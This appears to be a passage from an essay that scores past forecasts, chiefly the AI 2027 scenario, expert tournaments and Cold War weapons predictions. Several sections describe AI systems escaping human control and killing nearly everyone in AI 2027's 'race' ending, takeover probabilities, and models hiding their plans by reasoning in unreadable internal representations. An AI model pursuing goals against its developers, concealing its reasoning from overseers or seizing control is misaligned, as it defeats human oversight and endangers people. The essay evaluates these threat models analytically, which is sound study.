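The 30 per cent is only an example, and each expert would supply their own figure. The forecast covers how rivals respond, which is easier to observe than stability itself. It would miss changes that governments kept secret, and it would also count governments that used AI as an excuse for weapons they wanted anyway.

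Earlier deadlines would make the forecasts only a little easier to judge. If the risk is the same every year from the end of 2026, a 30 per cent chance by 2040 implies about a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2030, so four years without the event would be weak evidence about who was right.

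## Scenarios of rapid AI progress

Some forecasters of rapid AI progress give dates and figures for the next year or two, so people can already check much of what they wrote. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, which appeared online in April 2025. It tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems do more and more of its research until, by the end of 2027, they are better than people at every task. In the "race" ending, the AI systems escape human control and later kill nearly everyone, while in the "slowdown" ending the company holds back and people keep control.

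Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario. Eli Lifland ranks first on the leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's forecasts as a narrative.

### How the authors built the story

AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame, and comments from more than 100 people. The story was written in order, beginning with the months up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. That draft was then thrown away and the process started again. The hopeful ending was written last, as a branch from the same premises.

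For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Its estimate of when AI could take over programming came from a timeline model based on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the length of programming task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability, such as 80 per cent. It resembles the AI Security Institute's measure for hacking. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that.

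The model extended this trend, allowed for the chance that it would keep speeding up, and added time for the difference between METR's well-defined tasks and real programming. It produced a range of dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, this AI arrives in March 2027.

From then on, the story depends on AI speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this with a progress multiplier, where 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. They put the multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March 2027. They estimate that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power, so doubling the speed of work on algorithms makes overall progress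 only about 1.5 times as fast.

Kokotajlo and colleagues called their task "impossible" and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go. They considered their forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than their later ones, and thought progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. Their single most likely date was 2027, but their median dates were later, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. Many readers missed this distinction, and the group added a note about it in November 2025. If an event has a 5 per cent chance of happening before 2027, a 20 per cent chance in 2027 and a smaller chance in each later year, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 75 per cent chance that the event comes later.

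A story as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so the fair way to score it is one prediction at a time. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described a trade-off between detail and plausibility and said the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

### The score so far

| Kind of claim | Prediction | Outcome |
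|---|---|---|
| Capability | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, and 81% by the end of the year |
| Capability | Time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026 (80% reliability) | About three hours in April 2026 |
| Money | Leading company's yearly revenue: $18 billion in late 2025, $38 billion in September 2026 | About $20 billion, then about $65 billion |
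| Money | A company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | A much larger training run than any before it by late 2025 | Probably none larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |
| Behaviour | AI agents impressive but unreliable in mid-2025 | Right |
| Behaviour | No more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24 | Doubtful after July 2025 |
| Companies | Leader 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead |
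| Governments | China brings its AI research under central control in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The authors first graded their predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each numerical prediction, they calculated how fast events had moved relative to the scenario. For example, the scenario had a company worth $500 billion two months after publication, but OpenAI took six months, about a third of the predicted pace. Averaged over categories, events moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario's takeoff, from automated programming to superintelligence, runs from month 21 to month 33 after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would run from about month 32 to month 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

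The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 per cent, but seven of them were about computing power, so the authors preferred the lower figure. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Part of that rise came from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which had been badly wrong, so the rise overstates how much progress had sped up.

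The capability forecasts have had mixed results. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly than predicted. In February the authors found that time horizons were almost exactly on the path their model had implied, but growing at only 66 per cent of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. Since then time horizons seem to have fallen behind the model's path too, which reaches three working weeks, or about 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of many forecasts, thought in October that they were on track to reach about six hours by the end of the year. An indirect estimate from other test scores gives about 27 hours for September.

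Revenue forecasts were too low. Todd compares the story's figure of $38 billion for September 2026 with the roughly $65 billion that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was earning. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful but is only indirect evidence that AI can do research by itself.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65 per cent mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the authors' own estimate, the speed-up that AI gave to research was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. The criticism was serious because the research speed-up drives everything in the story after 2026. The authors' side replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction, but that doesn't address the research shortfall. In November they got better evidence from METR.

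The predictions about how AI systems would behave are harder to score. The authors described some as easy, such as the prediction that companies would train models to follow written principles, which was already happening. They marked their claim that extreme incidents had ended as doubtful, since xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, partly because of what users had asked it.

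AI 2027 has a section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", in which China merges its leading AI companies' research and builds a huge data centre beside a nuclear power plant. Its writers concede that this forecast was wrong. They were closer on China's technical position, putting its best models about six months behind America's when the gap was four months or somewhat more. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hackers by mid-2026, but in August they judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was.

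These errors matter for the rest of the plot. In the scenario, China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, the United States retaliates, and fear of losing to China becomes a reason not to slow down. That fear is a weaker reason without a Chinese national project. But real American companies are more closely matched than those in the story, so commercial competition could also discourage them from slowing down.

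Outside reviews have been mostly favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (autumn 2025) found that the predictions for mid-2025 had come true about a month late, and noted that these were the easiest to check. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had worked on the timeline estimates and found the scenario far-fetched, wrote a year later that many specific predictions looked uncomfortably close to reality.

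### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

In August 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story covering 2022 to 2026. It predicted that models would reason step by step in text before answering, and that companies would use more computing power on each answer. It also predicted training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, which the United States imposed in October 2022. The essay appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, presents AI 2027 as the essay's promised sequel.

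Some of its forecasts were too cautious. Kokotajlo expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero finished in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. His worst error was expecting AI propaganda and censorship to reshape politics. Second Thoughts quotes the AI 2027 team acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". As with *AI 2027*, he predicted the technology more accurately than what people and governments would do with it.

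The essay's reputation partly reflects selection. If 50 people had published such stories in 2021, one or two would have looked impressive by luck, and those would be the ones people still read. *AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's skill, because he was already known for his forecasts when he wrote it. Events have followed this scenario at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace, which is hard to attribute to chance.

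### Tournaments and expert panels

Other forecasters have predicted AI progress by assigning probabilities to fixed questions, so their errors are easier to measure. The largest such effort on catastrophic risks, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate, and the rest were "superforecasters" who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. They answered questions alone, then in groups where they tried to persuade one another.

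By the summer of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Their Brier scores on this question, where lower is better, are about 0.95 and 0.84. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

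They also underestimated AI progress on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcome a probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should therefore have trusted the experts more on the pace of AI, but not too much more, because all four results reflect the same surge in the same technology and are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

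The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The participants therefore did not consistently underestimate change. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's.

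The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of its forecasts with what happened, including two of his own that were higher than most. He also included a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
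|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panellists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
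| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of the 2024 survey) | September 2026 |

Every forecast in the table was too low or too late, and the last was 28 years too late. Todd himself had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He explains some of the errors on tests by noting that scores near the bottom of a scale tend to multiply, so a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Forecasters who expected scores to rise by a few points a year therefore forecast far too low.

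Experts also disagreed widely with one another. In a 2025 survey from the panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, also shows how much the wording of a question affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two ideas sound nearly the same.

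Forecasters have sometimes expected too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents predicted a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81 per cent. The respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, which Todd considers correct. Most errors in the past two years have been underestimates of what AI systems can do on tests and of how much customers will pay for them.

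### Arguments over the timeline model

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* drew the most detailed criticism. In June 2025 the blogger titotal argued that the model gave too much weight to an accelerating curve without enough evidence for it. If a time horizon takes four months to double and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. These add up to 40 months, after which the time horizon becomes infinite, whether it started at one minute or ten hours.

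Early data can't show whether the trend follows the accelerating curve or a steady doubling every four months. After a year, the first gives a tenfold increase and the second an eightfold one. After three years, the increases are nearly 4 million-fold and 512-fold. The accelerating curve would seem natural only to someone who already expected an explosion in AI progress, so the model's dates mostly reflected its authors' beliefs.

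In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland argued that people can't avoid acting on some guess about when advanced AI will arrive. For example, someone deciding whether to go to law school has to weigh years of expense against a career that AI might cut short. This is a good reason to make a model, but it doesn't make any particular curve more likely to be right. A July 2025 revision moved the model's median date back by a year and a half, and by August 2026 the authors agreed that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They now give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers and to company revenue.

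The forecast dates have moved both earlier and later since publication. The forecasts below refer to different milestones. An "automated coder" is good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone for research than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

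| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder: most likely year 2027; Lifland's median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: every author thinks it likely during 2027 |

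The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported the change in April. FutureSearch had expected later dates from the start because of research bottlenecks, AI companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. FutureSearch's reviewers note that the AI Futures Project's authors moved towards FutureSearch's view during 2025 and then moved back.

The biggest change followed a METR report on Anthropic in early November 2026. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the use of AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work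 would arrive before 2028, and called for a pause in developing the most advanced systems.

This was also a large forecasting error, and it again underestimated progress. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November a chance of under 4 per cent. If METR's findings were ten times as likely with a speed-up that large as with a smaller one, odds of 4 to 96 would become 40 to 96, or about a 29 per cent chance. Someone who trusted the model should therefore still have doubted the 1.7. The forecasters instead decided that the model was wrong, and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In their defence, most of their simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the model, also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

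Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, since more productive researchers can make better use of it. He also discusses an informal poll in which staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. He calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI models. His figures fit a rule in which a team's output grows with the square root of its size. Under that rule, making everyone seven times faster raises output as much as having 49 times as many people, so one in 49 researchers with AI could match the whole team without it.

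OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40 per cent. If research speed rises with the square root of staff numbers, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3, the square root of 1 ÷ 0.6. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is somewhat higher but far below seven. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that reports from staff may be too optimistic, and the poll was only one of their inputs.

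*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares AI's test results with data on how it performs inside companies. The time horizon at 80 per cent reliability was only about 12 minutes on real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, over a hundred times shorter than the 27 hours estimated from test scores. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, and Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be ahead. But 12 minutes is still only a fifteenth of the three hours that METR's own test gave in April. The critics have a good case that tests overstate what AI can do unaided in ordinary work, but a weaker one against the claim that AI is speeding up research, because a researcher can gain a lot from having AI do many short tasks.

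### Predictions of takeover

Nothing that has happened so far tests the "race" ending. No AI system has seized power, and *AI 2027* doesn't forecast a takeover by now. Besides being capable enough to take over, AI systems must acquire goals that conflict with their developers' goals, the developers must fail to notice or fail to act, and the systems must then win against people who resist. Revenue, test scores and data centres are evidence about whether AI will be capable enough, but hardly any evidence about the other steps.

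If someone puts the chance of superhuman AI by 2030 at 20 per cent, and the chance that it would take over if it existed at 25 per cent, the overall risk is 5 per cent. If meeting the milestones raises the first figure to 60 per cent, the overall risk rises to 15 per cent. For a sceptic who puts the second figure at 1 per cent, the same evidence would raise the risk from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. Meeting the milestones should worry both of them more, and it defeats the argument that the danger is too distant to matter. It doesn't settle their disagreement about how likely such AI would be to take over.

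In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 0.4 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert about 3 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 settled near-term questions and forecasts of long-term risk, so the results don't indicate which group is more likely to be right about extinction. Short-term skill may not carry over to such questions, or 38 questions, most of them not about AI, may be too few to reveal a connection.

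Tadepalli argues that the METR report gives many people with longer timelines no reason to change their minds. The report is about how fast AI is taking over AI research, which these people accept will happen. It does not address the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that exceeds experts in every field. They doubt that step because progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect.

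Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees potential for an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Like "could" in the missile forecasts of the 1990s, "potential" means only that the event is possible. If no takeover has happened by November 2027, that won't show that Christiano was wrong, and it will be strong evidence only against people who thought a takeover likely.

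A few of the claims in *AI 2027* lie between the milestones and the catastrophe, and these would be more informative to check. *AI 2027* predicts that by about April 2027 the most advanced models will stop reasoning in readable text and start using internal representations that people can't easily interpret. This matters to the plot because it makes it harder for OpenBrain's staff to see what its AI systems are planning. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, bad goals will be much easier to notice and their story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

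## Which methods and framings held up

For each case, the table sorts the forecasts by the four claims they combined. "Held" includes forecasts that came true late. "Unscorable" covers claims that lacked a date or a clear measure, depended on a condition that never arose, or are not yet due.

| Case | Device exists | Performs as claimed | Rivals' response | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles, 1957–84 | Held, usually late | Failed: accuracy overrated in the 1970s | Failed: too many ICBMs expected before 1961, too few after | Unscorable |
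| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1957–75 | Unscorable: most listed countries never tried | No claim | Failed in public lists; held in intelligence estimates from 1960 | Unscorable |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | Held for North Korea, 14 years late; failed for Iran and Iraq | Unscorable | Unscorable: nobody knows when leaders decided | No claim |
| Missile defence since 1961 | Held for ground-based interceptors; failed for lasers in orbit | Failed for nationwide defence | Partly held, after about 15 years | Unscorable |
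| Precision weapons, 1992–2001 | Held | Failed: sensors cannot find every target | Held: weaker states dug in and hid | Unscorable |
| Threats to nuclear forces, 2006–18 | Held | Failed for "unstoppable" hypersonic missiles | Failed in 2006; held in 2017 | Unscorable |
| Cyber war, 1991–2013 | Held | Failed for decisive attacks | Partly held | Held: Libicki's doubt that cyber threats would deter |
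| AI and nuclear forces, 2018–26 | Held so far | Unscorable | Unscorable | Unscorable |
| Rapid AI progress, 2021–25 | Held, somewhat late | Held for revenue; research speed-up disputed | Failed: China did not centralise its AI research | Unscorable |

Forecasters were usually right that a device would be built, but much worse at predicting how well it would work. In all five cases marked as failures, they expected too much of the weapon. Other predictions were too pessimistic. Sceptics thought hitting a missile with a missile was hopeless, and commentators dismissed Russia's glide bombs.

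Forecasts of how rivals would respond were more accurate about the direction of the response than about its size or timing. Lieber and Press were right in 2017 that arms racing was likely, and critics of missile defence were right that Russia would look for ways around it. Kennedy's figure of 15 to 25 nuclear states and the forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs were far too high. The intelligence estimates of the 1960s are the main exception, because analysts judged each country's motives as well as its abilities.

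Seven of the nine cases have no verdict on deterrence because nuclear war is too rare to test the forecasts. Libicki's forecast could be checked because states often attack one another's networks.

The table leaves out developments that nobody forecast. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, argue that the greatest risk may now come more from unplanned uses of technology and their slow effects on society than from new devices. Small drones are a good example, since their makers designed them for hobbyists and aerial photographers. Langan Riekhof and Lin also cite the first Soviet atomic bomb, which they say came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates predicted. That overstates the error, since the CIA's most probable date was only four years after the test.

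### Grading forecasts in bulk

Famous cases are a biased sample because people remember spectacular errors, so some researchers have graded large sets of forecasts instead. In one project for the Pentagon, analysts collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

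Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon did. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts predicted the most events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods predicted dates most accurately. Consistent with this pattern, CIA analysts correctly predicted the new Soviet heavy bomber but got its date wrong by ten years.

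The success rates usually quoted from this research are about 38 per cent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and about 14 per cent for longer ones. Kott and Perconti gave 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 a much higher score, 76 per cent, but they used a looser test. They asked whether the device existed by 2020 and allowed partial credit, whereas the Pentagon's analysts counted a success only if the event happened near the predicted date.

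The rule for scoring forecasts can greatly change how accurate they appear. Suppose 100 forecasters each name a different device that will exist by 2020, and the devices appear at a steady 3.8 a year from 2001. If a forecast counts as a success when its device exists by the end of 2020, 76 per cent succeed. If the device must appear between 2018 and 2022, only 19 per cent do.

Neither rule measures skill unless someone also knows how hard the questions were. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on behalf of a philanthropic foundation and found little. Most long-range forecasters had not said how confident they were, and few had provided a simpler forecast, such as a trend line, for comparison. Fye and colleagues compared forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser found that benchmark unconvincing. He then paid for a follow-up on longer horizons,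 Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report*, and found its results hard to learn from as well.

A smaller study is more informative because the forecasters gave some idea of their confidence. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale and judged about 45 of the 100 accurate. Business computing and satellite broadcasting were among the best-rated forecasts. Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence was among the four worst, along with human hibernation.

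Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct, and no other field did better than 50 per cent. Albright attributes the difference to a steady improvement in the capability and cost of computing that was already visible in 1967. This supports Fye and colleagues' finding about trends, as do Kott and Perconti's scores for information technologies.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list of 100 very likely innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. The wording is ambiguous, but he has a good argument for his reading. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that could be as high as five to one, or 83 per cent, so they must have considered the 100 more likely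 than that. If they gave each of the 100 a probability of 90 per cent, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time.

### Experts, alone and in panels

RAND developed the Delphi method partly to avoid depending on one confident expert. In a 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, panels estimated when developments in science, automation, space and weapons would occur. Panelists answered anonymously and saw a summary of the group's answers between rounds, so they could learn from one another without a senior or forceful member swaying the rest.

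Averaging opinions helps, as it did in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, but it removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If twenty experts all expect fusion power ten years too early, the median forecast will also be ten years too early, and the experts may become more confident when they see that their colleagues agree.

Vague wording is another obstacle to grading such panels. Muehlhauser quotes forecasts from 1964 that take the same form as Delphi results, with a range of years for each development. One reads "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", but doesn't specify how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Another was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That came true early on if thousands of users count as wide access, but was false if it takes millions.

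Tetlock's work on expert judgement used questions with definite answers, so the forecasts could be checked. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock 2020) reports that events his experts called certain happened only 80 per cent of the time. People who explained politics with one big idea forecast less accurately than those who drew on many.

Tetlock then recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. By his and Scoblic's account, the best volunteers scored 30 per cent better than CIA analysts who could read classified information. These volunteers broke questions into parts, started from base rates and updated often. This is the strongest evidence for any method of judgement, but most of the questions concerned events only a month to a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good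 Judgment Project*. The organisers also chose questions whose sensible answers lay between 10 and 90 per cent, which excludes rare disasters.

Evidence about longer horizons is mixed. Scoblic and Tetlock write that even the best forecasters approach random guessing three to five years out. Muehlhauser checked the scores in Tetlock's 2005 book and found a smaller decline than he had assumed on first hearing that claim. In their 2023 study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help in forecasting slow processes that experts have studied for decades, but the experts Lugar surveyed still expected far too many new nuclear states.

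Security officials may be worse judges of their own uncertainty than Tetlock's volunteers. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending defence colleges. They made more than 60,000 judgements, mostly about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time.

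The officials' average Brier score was 0.28, so the typical official would have done better by answering 50 per cent to everything. Officials who spent two minutes reading about earlier groups' overconfidence averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not.

These were quick answers to a survey, whereas official forecasts go through drafts and reviews. Friedman points out that an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found the analysts underconfident. But careful procedure doesn't guarantee accuracy. Sherman Kent staffed his CIA estimates office with career analysts and imposed a strict method on them, hoping for a science of prediction, but Scoblic concludes in *Beacon and Warning* that the office's estimates were often wrong. Its proliferation forecasts did improve after embassies and internal reviewers told the analysts where they had gone wrong. Think-tank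 authors seldom get such feedback.

### Scenarios and wargames

Scenario planners object that scoring misses the purpose of their work. Scoblic and Tetlock trace the method to RAND's early failures at calculation. RAND's first attempt to model a nuclear strategy recommended a fleet of ageing bombers that would carry no bombs and serve only to overwhelm Soviet air defences. Kahn thought imagined cases could supply the experience of nuclear war that the past did not. Planners since then have typically picked two important uncertainties, combined their extreme values into four possible worlds, and worked out how each could come about. In Scoblic and Tetlock's summary, scenarios "are not supposed to be predictive". They are meant to shake people's assumptions and help them adapt.

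A scenario can be useful without being accurate if somebody uses it to rehearse a decision, as the US Navy did with its early carrier games. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) makes a similar argument about forecasts in general. But then someone has to check whether the forecast improved a decision, and forecasters complain that there is no consistent evidence that scenario planning does this.

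Scenarios also tend to turn into predictions. Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, and then listed 100 very likely innovations. Readers also mistake scenarios for predictions, because detail makes a story more believable. They may judge a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first.

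A set of scenarios that covers every possibility avoids error but gives little help. In 2020 RAND published four futures for China in 2050, called "Triumphant", "Ascendant", "Stagnant" and "Imploding". One of them will probably look roughly right. Scoblic and Tetlock propose attaching to each scenario a cluster of short-term questions that forecasters can answer with probabilities, which can be scored later. For "Triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023, neither of which happened.

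Those two results are very weak evidence about 2050, because both events were unlikely even if China was on its way to triumph. A good question has an answer that is much more likely under one scenario than under the others. Suppose the four futures are equally likely, and growth above 5 per cent has an 80 per cent chance under "Triumphant China" and a 40 per cent chance under each of the others. The probability of "Triumphant China" then rises from 25 to 40 per cent if growth exceeds 5 per cent, and falls to 10 per cent if it doesn't.

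RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus have since turned the idea into a procedure. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman break each scenario into drivers and then into observable signals. They turn the signals into questions with definite answers, keep the most informative ones, and revise the scenarios as results come in. There is no long-range record yet to show whether this works better than either method alone.

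In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent, while 41 superforecasters gave a median of 1 per cent. The median expert also saw a 25 per cent chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe. An expert who held all three views should lower the 5 per cent estimate to about 3.3 per cent if 2030 passes without an invasion, since (0.05 − 0.25 × 0.10) ÷ 0.75 is about 0.033.

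The same survey also suggests that some questions are not worth asking. The median respondent's forecast was the same whether or not submarines became easier to detect, although writers on strategic stability have worried about this for years. Either those writers exaggerate the effect or the respondents had not thought it through, and the survey results don't show which.

Wargames are good at exposing options that planners have overlooked and at showing how people reason under pressure, as Schneider's crisis games did, but they are poor at estimating probabilities. If none of six games ends in nuclear use, the chance of nuclear use per game could still be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The designers also choose the technology, the opponent and sometimes the effects of nuclear weapons, as in Vickers and Martinage's games. Friedman thinks games could test whether groups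 judge uncertainty better than individuals, but he expects it to be hard to vary one element of a game while holding the rest constant.

### Why the errors lean one way

The misjudgements of performance in the table concern both sides' weapons. For different reasons, American officials overrated missile defences and American analysts overrated the accuracy of Soviet weapons.

In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin attributes optimism about one's own weapons partly to psychology and partly to budgets. People who want a weapon to work ask "Can I believe this?" of good news and "Must I believe this?" of bad news, so they give a successful test more weight than a failed one. Programme managers who are candid about problems may also lose money to rival programmes. Lin's examples include the US Navy's rail gun, which was meant to fire shells using electromagnetism. Officials and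 contractors called it revolutionary, but its barrels wore out quickly and it needed more power than ships could easily supply. The navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million over 15 years.

Optimists also tend to forget that the other side will react. Lin calls this the "fallacy of the last move", a term he takes from the weapons scientist Herbert York. American officials expected missiles with several warheads to give the United States a lead that would last a generation. The Soviet Union soon built its own, which were larger and could carry more warheads. By the end of the 1970s, Americans were worrying about a Soviet first strike with the kind of weapon the United States had introduced.

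Lin picked cases of hype, so his examples show how optimism arises but not how common it is. He accepts that people can also be too pessimistic. In the 1970s many doubted that satellite navigation would work, and auditors complained that the armed forces had not formally established a need for it. He cites Amara's Law, the idea that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Small drones fit the law well. But the law doesn't specify how long the short and long runs are, so its defenders can explain away almost any result.

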